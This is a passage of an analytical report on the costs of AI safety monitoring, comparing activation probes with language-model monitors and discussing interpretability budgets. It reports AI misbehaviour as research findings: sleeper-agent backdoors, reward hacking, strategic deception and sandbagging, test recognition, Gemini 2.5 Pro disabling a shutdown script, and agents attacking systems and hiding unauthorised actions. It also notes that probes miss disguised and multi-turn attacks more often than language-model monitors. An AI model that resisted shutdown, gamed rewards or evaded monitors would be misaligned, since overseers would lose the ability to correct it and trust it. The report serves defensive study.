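A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it adds very little compute. With d dimensions in the residual stream, the simplest probe takes 2d FLOPs per token, or 2dL if it reads all L layers. A second language model used as a monitor has to run its own forward pass over the same text, which takes about 2N FLOPs per token for N parameters.

In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe on every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 dimensions takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, a probe on all sixty layers would add less than 0.001% to the compute per token, and a monitor as large as the model would double it.

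Probes save computation but lose some accuracy. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a 1% false alarm rate, probes caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations, while a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters caught about 55%.

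### Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons

Kramár and colleagues trained Google's Gemini probes on short requests for help with cyberattacks, which security experts had selected and labelled. They added harmless requests that look similar, such as questions about a famous data breach, along with synthetic conversations and samples of ordinary traffic. When they set the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The table compares the probe they chose for further study with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same task.

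| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 7% | 14% |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 9% | 9% |
| Missed attacks, long requests | 3% | 6% |
| Missed attacks, conversations over several turns | 26% | 14% |
| Missed attacks, deliberately disguised requests | 42% | 21% |

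The probe is about as good as Flash on single, undisguised requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It misses about twice as many attacks as Flash when they build up over a conversation or hide their purpose. When Flash checked only the cases the probe was unsure about, the combination made fewer errors overall than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Error was lowest when the probe passed about 8% of requests to Flash, though the error bars are wide.

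Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues trained its probe on synthetic conversations between users and an assistant, labeled by a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4. A quarter of the available data was enough to train the probe.

Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to classify the exchange after every token so that the system can stop an answer partway through. A harmful exchange may also begin harmlessly. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight to the positions with the highest averages. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange then adds little to the training loss, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

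The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a stored test set when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The attacks came from red-teamers, who try to break a system's safeguards so that its developer can fix them. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. In the AUROC comparisons between layers, one middle layer was nearly as good as the best, so the extra layers may help here because the limit on false alarms is strict.

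In the full system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide which exchanges to flag for refusal. Anthropic ran this alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight test questions.

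The system uses about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design in which one classifier read everything, but part of that saving comes from newer models and better software. A comparison with Anthropic's previous two-stage system isolates the probe's contribution better. In that system, a small language model read all the traffic and passed on about 10% of it, using 77% of the total compute. Removing that model's compute and reducing the share passed on from 10% to 5.5% would cut the total by a factor of about eight, which is the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

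The original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used no probes. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The new system uses 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's later implementation of the original design, which suggests that it adds around 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

Goodfire reports that the monitors it built for malicious hacking detect 93% of malicious sessions on Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. The company says they cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with about $200,000 for a language model doing the same job.

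### One harmful exchange in 100,000

Because serious misuse is rare, a monitor's false alarm rate matters more than it seems to. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a probe detects 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A language model checks everything the probe flags, confirming 90% of the flagged harmful exchanges and clearing 98% of the flagged harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million exchanges.

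| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the probe | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | 8.6 | 20 |

The probe alone produces about 105 false alarms for every true one. If a person needed five minutes to review each flagged exchange, reviewing the flags from a million exchanges would take 84 hours. Raising detection to 100% would barely help, since there would still be 100 false alarms per true one. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the ratio to about 11 to one.

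The second check leaves a little over two false alarms for each true one and cuts the reading time to under two and a half hours. At Goodfire's prices, the probe costs $185 and the second check about $202, at 20 cents for each of roughly 1,010 flagged exchanges. Together they cost under $400, compared with $200,000 for having the language model read everything. But the detection rate falls from 95% to about 86%, because each stage misses some harmful exchanges.

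A lab can recover some of that loss by lowering the probe's threshold, since a false alarm at the first stage leads only to another check. If the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, as Anthropic's does, that check would cost about $11,000. That is still an eighteenth of the cost of reading every exchange, but the second check would account for nearly all of the total cost.

Even at a very low refusal rate, most refusals can be mistakes. Refusing 0.05% of exchanges means refusing 500 in a million. If only ten of the million were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be wrong.

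These calculations assume that the second check is no more likely to flag harmless exchanges that the probe wrongly flagged than other harmless exchanges. If both monitors tend to flag the same harmless exchanges, such as chemistry homework, the second check removes fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, their probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This is a good reason to pair a probe with a model that reads the text.

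Some systems have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring the company's internal traffic with activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation, before people respond.

### Reward hacking during training

Reward hacking can be so common that false alarms hardly matter. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks. Goodfire's description of reward hacking is broad, and includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions as well as more blatant cheating.

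Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represents, the researchers searched for internet text that activates it strongly, and found passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests and about an AI system that hid information to cheat. This makes it less likely that the direction just tracks some quirk of the code examples. Goodfire also says that its probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes also work well outside their training data.

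A monitor can be cheap without using activations. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small transformer on transcripts of agents' work. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 83% of reward hacking, compared with 71% for a language model given the same information. The transformer cost about a ten-thousandth as much per transcript.

If half the attempts involved reward hacking, a monitor with these error rates would give about 17 true alarms for every false one. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, the same monitor would give about 6,000 false alarms for every true one. A lab can therefore act on the alarms in bulk during training. Goodfire suggests using the alarms to pause runs and find broken or impossible tasks, so that developers can fix them before training continues.

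The accuracy of these small monitors depends on labelled examples from similar tasks. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared language-model monitors with probes and with classifiers based on word frequencies. The methods trained on task-specific data performed best on six of nine tasks and tended to do best on unfamiliar data too. A lab should therefore try a word-frequency classifier before anything more complicated.

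Language models used as monitors also need labels. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to score attempts from 0 to 10. The researchers set the score threshold using labelled data from the same tasks, because they found the scores hard to calibrate accurately any other way.

Reward hacking is also expensive to confirm, because a single step may look innocent until someone reads the rest of the episode. An extreme case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, which consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. A lab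 could not analyse every training episode that thoroughly, but it could analyse a few that a cheap monitor had flagged.

### Deception and evaluation awareness

An expert can tell whether a request asks for help with an attack by reading it. But deception depends on what the model believes, and evaluation awareness depends on whether it has recognised a test. Neither can be read directly from a transcript, so researchers have to create examples where they think they know whether the model is being deceptive or has recognised a test.

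One way to test a monitor is to train the behaviour it should detect into a model. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* used models that behave normally until a trigger makes them misbehave. The difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" gave a direction that predicted misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Whether a prompt would trigger the misbehaviour was unusually prominent in these models' activations, and Anthropic leaves open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

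Another way is to put a model in situations that tend to produce deception. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* tests probes on a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately underperforms. The researchers allowed at most 1% false alarms on neutral chat, which is still up to 10,000 per million exchanges. False alarms may be more common when an agent is negotiating a business deal, where withholding information can be legitimate.

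A monitor can also score well on tests by relying on the wrong cue. *Probing is not enough* describes a probe for detecting whether a model is aware of being monitored. Its AUROC was a perfect 1.00, but removing one tag from the prompts reduced it to 0.50, the same as guessing. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference, so the probe had learned to recognise the tag.

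Without reliable labels, a lab can't measure the detection and false alarm rates used in the base-rate calculation. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, a researcher in applied interpretability, argues that every type of monitoring becomes much harder when developers don't know what they are looking for. With confirmed cases, they can train a probe or give a language model examples to follow. For these two domains, collecting confirmed cases may be a better use of money than running a probe over more traffic.

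### How the domains compare

| Domain | Source of labels | How often it occurs | What a reviewer has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Security experts | Rare in ordinary traffic | Often one request, sometimes a conversation |
| Weapons misuse | Synthetic exchanges and red-teamers | Very rare | Usually one exchange |
| Reward hacking | Tasks with known loopholes, reviewed transcripts | 50–96% of attempts in Goodfire's tests | Often a whole episode |
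| Deception | Planted or staged examples | Unknown | The episode, plus evidence of what the model believed |
| Evaluation awareness | No direct source | Common in some tests, rare in real chats | Unclear, since the model may never mention it |

Running a probe takes almost no compute in any of these domains, so the domains differ in the work needed to label data and handle alarms. Monitoring for weapons misuse requires an extremely low false alarm rate, but a second check takes little compute because it only has to read a short exchange. Reward hacking is easier to find but takes longer to confirm. People who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them, so when monitoring for cyber misuse, both the probe and Flash raised false alarms far more often on harmless security questions than on ordinary requests.

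### Unfamiliar inputs and new models

A monitor that works on test data can fail when the inputs change, even if nobody is trying to fool it. Long inputs have caused the most trouble. Anthropic found in earlier work that when a probe averages its scores over all the tokens, a short dangerous passage in a long text has little effect on the result. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a probe of this kind missed 14% of attacks in short requests and 99% in long ones.

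Using only the highest score creates the opposite problem, because an input of a million tokens has a million chances to trigger a false alarm. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The researchers' preferred design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which gave the 3% misses and 1.2% false alarms in the table above. It needed only short inputs for training. Training an attention-based probe on long inputs reduced the overall error from 2.6% to 2.4% but took 22 times as much compute. With a 10,000-dimensional residual stream, the activations for one million-token input take up 20 gigabytes at a single layer, so the training data no longer fits in the processors' memory.

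Probe design mattered much more than the random starting point. Kramár and colleagues trained every probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best. The gap between the best design and a simple averaging probe was more than 13 times the typical gain from picking the best starting point.

Probes do not carry over reliably between models, so a new model usually needs its own. For the made-up model, collecting activations from 100,000 labelled exchanges of 1,000 tokens each takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, only about 0.0002% of pretraining. The activations fill 2 terabytes for one layer or 120 terabytes for all sixty, so storage is a reason to read fewer layers if accuracy allows it.

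Labels and testing take more effort. Labelled requests for cyberattacks remain usable, but a new model may find ways of earning reward that its predecessor never tried and the old labels don't cover. The lab also has to set the threshold again. If the false alarm rate in the base-rate example drifted from 0.1% to 0.3%, false alarms would triple. The lab can check that rate fairly easily because harmless traffic is plentiful. Measuring the detection rate requires new attacks, and repeating Anthropic's 1,736 hours of red-teaming would take one person roughly a year.

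## What labs disclose about spending and priorities

The compute and staff time a lab sets aside for interpretability limit how many dictionaries it can train and how many audits and monitors it can run. No leading lab appears to publish how much it sets aside. The closest figure comes from Anthropic and covers all of its safety work.

### Anthropic's 6%

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic proposes that labs report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab allocates its compute. Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

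Anthropic estimated that, from July 13 to 20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute and AI-driven research and development used about 12%. The EconoTimes article *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* does not list the activities that count as safety or give a separate share for interpretability. The two percentages may overlap, since a safety experiment run by Claude agents could count toward both.

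If all interpretability counts as safety, it used at most 6% that week. The true share is probably much lower, because safety work at a large lab usually also includes evaluations, red-teaming and research on training methods.

A lab can put substantial effort into safety research with a small share of its compute. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 study in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents' 800 hours of work used roughly $18,000 of compute,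 though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A budget of $100 million would pay for more than 5,000 studies of that size, far more than a lab would have the people to choose and check.

People's time also seems scarcer than compute, judging by the September figures on oversight. According to Ifeng, one monitoring system checks the actions of Anthropic's agents before they happen, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000. A second reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

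An NLA could cover far more than 50 transcripts. Explaining 50 tokens in each of the 100,000 transcripts would produce 2.5 billion tokens of text, which would take 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model. That is about an eighth of the compute needed to harvest one layer's activations and train a dictionary on them. But it would produce five million explanations a week, and another model would have to read nearly all of them.

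### Why the share does not convert into dollars

Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Taking 6% of the third-quarter total, or $600 million, would not be a reliable way to estimate what Anthropic spent on safety compute that quarter.

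The 6% is a share of research and development compute, while the $10 billion also pays for running Claude for customers. To convert the 6% into dollars, an outsider would need to know how much of the $10 billion goes to research and development. The table shows how much the result depends on that missing number.

| Assumed share of spending that goes to research and development | 6% of that amount, per quarter |
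|---|---|
| 30% | $180 million |
| 50% | $300 million |
| 70% | $420 million |

Even these sums rest on the assumptions that one week in July was typical of the quarter and that a dollar buys the same amount of compute throughout the company. None of them is an estimate of interpretability spending, which could be a small part of any of them.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety compute. It said that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team it announced for this work, and interpretability was part of the plan.

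Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and that it never received anything close to 20%.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would have been a smaller share of its total each year, because the amount was fixed. OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year, by You's estimate. If its compute grew at the same rate, 20% of the July 2023 total would be less than 1% of the total three years later. A lab that wants safety work to keep pace with its growth therefore has to promise a share of its current compute and specify which total the share is measured against.

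It is also unclear how much of such a budget interpretability research could have used. Sutskever and Leike co-wrote the GPT-4 dictionary study (Gao et al.), whose scaling curve stops at about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

### What other labs publish

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the 2023 pledge with a published figure for safety compute, and Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to publish one either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates of the total compute of these four developers and Anthropic, but each total combines research, training and running models for users. OpenAI has disclosed that, as of October 2026, activation probes are the first stage of its internal monitoring.

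Some observers count publications instead. A LessWrong post, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, describes a clear fall in the safety share of Anthropic's research output, but notes that the amount of safety work may not have changed, because capabilities and product teams may have started publishing more. Publication counts are an even weaker guide to interpretability compute, since a short post can describe a month-long training run and a long paper may have needed only a few GPU-hours.

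Better disclosure would require an agreed line between safety and capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield propose one for limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify everything perfectly, and would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work escape the limit. Interpretability work can be both safety and capabilities work. When Anthropic traced the foreign-language answers of Claude Opus 4.6 to faulty training data, it both made a safety finding and fixed a product. Westover and Sheffield do not worry much about activities that use very little compute, which would include most probes but perhaps not a set of dictionaries for every layer.

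Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could report what it uses compute for. It would log each workload's GPU-hours, the model and data involved, and a label such as research, monitoring or serving customers. An auditor would check the log and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would be too easy to game, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead. The log would show an interpretability budget only if companies labeled interpretability separately. Compute for probes on customers' traffic might be logged as monitoring, so a figure for research alone would omit it.

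A lab that devotes more compute to safety has to take it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed. Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also delays the benefits customers would get from the finished frontier model. If those benefits are above a certain threshold, the lab gives up less by taking the compute from customers alone; otherwise, it should take some from capability research as well.

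In the model's baseline version, taking compute from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These results depend on an assumed rate at which safety compute reduces risk, which nobody has measured. The model also treats safety research as a single activity, so it can't be used to decide how much should go to interpretability.

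### Two strategies

The size of the budget matters less if a lab spends it on the wrong kind of work, and interpretability researchers disagree about which kind to prioritize.

One strategy is to break the network into parts that people can understand, then describe how those parts interact to produce everything the model does. This requires wide dictionaries at every layer and tools that connect the layers, and the lab has to fund most of this work before it knows which questions it will need to answer.

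The other strategy starts from an existing safety problem, such as a model that behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers try the simplest method that might work and build a more complicated one only if that fails. Most of the spending then goes on studying the checkpoint where the problem appears, and much of it is for staff time.

### Google DeepMind's reasons for changing course

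Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from the first strategy to the second. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons.

Models had become more interesting to study because they now cheated at tasks and recognised tests, which earlier models had rarely done. Researchers had also learned to plant problems with known answers. But a complete account of how a model works still seemed far out of reach. The reconstruction error of dictionaries showed no sign of disappearing, and models that use tools and reason at length are harder to describe than models that answer in one step. When a researcher disables one component of a model, others can also compensate, which hides what the disabled one did.

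The team also thought it had measured its progress badly. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how well they reconstructed activations with few active features, but could not tell how much a lower error mattered. It learned more from practical tests such as the comparison with probes on harmful requests. Timing also mattered, because the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) arrives within two to five years.

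Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a goal that would make future AI safer, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested.
2. Find a task on a current model that measures progress towards the goal.
3. Try prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing before developing a new method.

The team still allows open-ended exploration, but it aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. It then looks for a task that could prove the idea wrong.

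One of their examples needed no interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal when it learned that the system would shut it down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They had considered methods that read activations, but these were expensive to apply to a model of that size.

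Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests before release, partly because it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic researchers computed a direction for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction, even though they take far more compute to train.

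Nanda and colleagues picked both examples to support their argument, and in both the researchers already knew which behaviour to investigate. The planted motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 was harder to find, and agents without an NLA rarely found it unless they could search the training data. The simplest methods were not enough in that case, but it still makes sense to start with them as long as the lab has money left for the next step when they fail.

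In the post, Nanda and colleagues describe work on complete accounts as one bet among several. They argue only that an additional researcher is likely to achieve more by working on practical problems, and they want to judge both kinds of work by their results on tasks. In an interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda went further and said that the most ambitious version of the field's original goal was probably dead.

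### Anthropic's shift a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team had long been the most prominent advocate of a complete account. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aims are to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

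Part of the reason is that Anthropic needs to establish what happened when models misbehave and explain it to the public. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining such cases often requires knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted.

Lindsey also worries that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, labs will have to rely more on methods that read activations.

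Both teams have therefore turned to present problems, but their approaches lead to different spending. Google DeepMind's rule often favours reading what the model writes, because it is quick and takes little compute. Anthropic expects that method to become less reliable and wants to develop and test alternatives before it does. The shutdown case is a good argument for Google DeepMind's approach, but it involved a 2025 model whose written reasoning openly revealed its confusion. To choose between the approaches, a lab could check how often its newest model solves problems without writing out the steps, and spend more on activation-based monitors if that rate is rising.

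Anthropic still does basic research. Lindsey's update also covers work on how models think and how what they learn in training carries over to new situations, but at levels of description other than individual mechanisms. Lindsey's team explores more freely than Google DeepMind recommends. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful for guiding the research. In one project, researchers started with a vague question about what a chat model's "Assistant" character is and worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent the character. Nanda and colleagues think this freedom suits a team with early access to new frontier models, where there is almost always something to find, but they are less confident that it would suit others.

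### The case for long-term work

Critics of the change argue that practical tests can select the wrong research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that don't carry the same overhead. It argues that the research that survives will be whatever beats those competitors now, even if it adds little understanding. Its example is NLAs, whose explanations cannot be traced to specific parts of an activation and may describe thoughts the model never had.

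That description of NLAs is fair, but they can still be useful. In the reward-model game, agents could test an NLA's suggestions by other means, and their success rate rose. The objection is stronger when a lab wants to rely on the text itself, as Anthropic found when it could draw only weak conclusions from NLA explanations of the cybersecurity incidents.

A second argument, from the history of science, is that Newton could not have predicted most of the uses of mechanics, and a funder who demanded a practical result within ten years might have rejected his work. Supporters of the practical approach reply that most progress comes from many smaller improvements, and that research without any test of success can go wrong for years before anyone notices. There is evidence for both views. Google DeepMind's year of work on reconstruction error is an example of research going wrong in this way,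 but researchers knew where to place the NLA that revealed the motive in Haiku 3.5 only because of earlier, longer-running research.

The most important argument for a complete account is that it could eventually let a lab promise that a model has no hidden motive. A successful probe or audit shows that a problem is present, but to rule out a hidden motive, researchers would need to know that they had examined everything that could contain one. Problem-driven tools cannot give them that assurance. In AuditBench, these tools did worst in the most important case, and none helped much on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess.

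But a lab cannot get that assurance today, however much it spends. Even OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 lost information that the model used in its predictions, and the lost information could include the motive an auditor was looking for. The realistic case for long-term work is that it may produce better methods, which labs will need if models become better at hiding problems. Training more dictionaries of the present kind would do little to produce those methods.

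Long-term research usually shows fewer results over a few months than work on current problems, so a lab that wants to continue it has to budget for it separately. The two strategies can share much of their compute, because a lab can use the same stored activations to train a probe for a current problem and to test a new kind of dictionary. Researchers are harder to share. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on problem-driven interpretability across the field, so moving even five people from one strategy to the other would be a significant change.

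## A worked budget

Under any strategy, a lab has to turn its budget into a list of runs. The example below uses the costs from earlier sections and one rule for dividing the money.

### The allocation rule

A lab should divide its GPU-hours so that the last hour spent on each option it uses reduces expected undetected harm by the same amount. Otherwise, it could lower the total harm by moving an hour from a less effective option to a more effective one. An option should get no hours if its first hour would reduce harm by less than the last hour spent on the others.

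An option is one tool, used at one layer and checkpoint of one model to look for one class of harm. To find the expected undetected harm in a risk domain, multiply the chance that the model has the problem, the harm it would do if nobody found it, and the chance that the plan misses it. The first two numbers together make up the domain's weight, w. If c GPU-hours find the problem with probability p(c), the total is

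H = Σ wᵢ × (1 − pᵢ(cᵢ))

The rule then makes wᵢ × pᵢ′(cᵢ) equal for every domain that receives any compute, where p′ is the extra chance of detection from one more GPU-hour.

"Undetected" must mean not detected in time to act. In value-of-information theory, a check's value is how much its result improves a decision, so a check that could not change what the lab does is worth nothing. Finding faulty training examples is worth more at an early checkpoint than a week before release.

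Search theory, which grew out of hunting submarines in the Second World War, supplies a formula for p. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives it by assuming that each small bit of effort, Δ, has the same chance of finding a target that is still hidden, whatever the earlier effort covered. With a chance of 1% per GPU-hour,

p(c + Δ) = p(c) + (1 − p(c)) × Δ/100

which leads to p(c) = 1 − e^(−c/100). The chance of detection is 63% after 100 GPU-hours and 86% after 200.

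Braga considers this formula conservative, because a ship that sweeps an area in neat strips never covers the same water twice. But it may be too optimistic for interpretability. The output of the NLA two-thirds of the way through Claude Haiku 3.5 never mentioned the planted motive, and many more hours with it might not have helped. For a tool that misses some things however long it is used, the curve levels off below 100%.

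### Three domains and 300 GPU-hours

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab has 300 GPU-hours and three risk domains: deception with a weight of 8, cyber misuse with 4, and reward hacking with 1. Detection follows the formula above in each domain.

Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, gives the general solution, which Koopman published in 1957. In the terms used here it is

cᵢ = 100 × ln(wᵢ/μ)

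where μ is the weight left undetected in each domain that receives money. For this budget μ is 1.26, so deception gets about 185 GPU-hours and cyber misuse about 115. Reward hacking gets none, because its whole weight is below 1.26. The plan leaves 1.26 + 1.26 + 1, or about 3.5 units of weighted risk, undetected. An equal split leaves 4.8.

Suppose the lab has misjudged reward hacking and its true weight is 8. The "optimal" plan then leaves about 10.5 units, and the equal split leaves 7.4. A lab that followed the "optimal" plan may also not notice the mistake, because it allocated nothing to looking for reward hacking.

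A minimum spend per domain limits this kind of loss. So does a reserve, which the lab holds back until it knows more.

| Plan | Undetected if reward hacking has weight 1 | Undetected if it has weight 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 185 on deception, 115 on cyber misuse | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 on each | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Minimum of 50 each (160, 90 and 50) | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Minimum of 20 each, 60 held in reserve | 3.6 | 7.4 if the lab learns in time, 9.3 if not |

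The plan with a reserve does almost as well as the optimum when the estimates are right, and as well as the equal split when they are wrong and the lab finds out. But with 20 GPU-hours, the lab would find a reward-hacking problem only 18% of the time, so it may have to find out another way, such as from another company's incident.

Minimums waste compute when the estimates are good. In this example, a minimum of 50 raises undetected risk by 9% if the weights are correct. It is worthwhile only if the lab thinks there is at least a 12% chance that reward hacking's weight is really 8. With ten minor domains on the list, a minimum of 20 each would use two-thirds of the budget, and anyone could claim a share by adding another domain.

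A lab can answer part of this objection by accounting for its uncertainty when it sets the weights. Undetected harm is proportional to weight, so the lab should use the average of an uncertain weight. If it gives a 20% chance to a weight of 8 and an 80% chance to a weight of 1, the average is 2.4, and the rule assigns reward hacking about 43 GPU-hours without a separate minimum. If the chance of a weight of 8 is below about 4%, the rule assigns none. A minimum is still useful for a lab that doesn't trust its own probabilities, and overconfidence seems likely when nobody has looked at a domain before.

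The weights don't have to be precise. In one of Braga's examples, a target is in one of four equal areas, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Searching only the most likely area finds it 35% of the time, and searching all four equally finds it 39% of the time. Dividing the effort in proportion to the probabilities finds it 44% of the time, and Koopman's formula raises this only to 46%.

The speed of the tools matters as much as the weights. Hohzaki describes a version of the problem in which a unit of effort achieves more in some places than in others. If detecting deception took ten times as many GPU-hours as detecting reward hacking, the first GPU-hour spent on deception would reduce undetected risk by less than the first spent on reward hacking, even though deception has eight times the weight. Money for detecting deception might then do more good if spent on research into better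 tools.

Koopman's problem also assumes a stationary target. Hohzaki's survey mostly covers targets that choose where to hide. Training can have a similar effect if it penalises only the misbehaviour that monitors detect. A lab worried about this should set its weights by the harm a problem could do, and rely less on how often it has seen the problem in the places it already checks.

### Choosing layers that overlap

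The three domains are separate, so an hour spent on one does nothing for the others. But layers overlap, so the lab has to count only what each new layer adds. For example, a tool at layer 36 finds much of what a tool at layer 33 would find.

Suppose a lab tests its tools on 100 planted problems. A tool at layer 36 finds 60 of them, and one at layer 33 finds 58, including 55 that the layer 36 tool also found. A tool at layer 20 finds only 40, but the layer 36 tool missed 25 of those. The two best single layers, 36 and 33, together find 63 problems, while layers 36 and 20 find 85.

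Engineers face the same problem when they place sensors. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) uses pilot data on how readings at different places vary together, then adds sensors one at a time, each where it reveals most about the places that still have none. The paper proves that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor must never become more useful because others are already in place. Two layers that reveal a problem only in combination would break that condition.

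Krause and colleagues also warn against placing sensors wherever the readings are most uncertain, because this puts them at the edges of the room, where they partly measure the space outside it. A lab that picked the layers least like one another could similarly end up with the first and last layers, where useful features are often scarcer.
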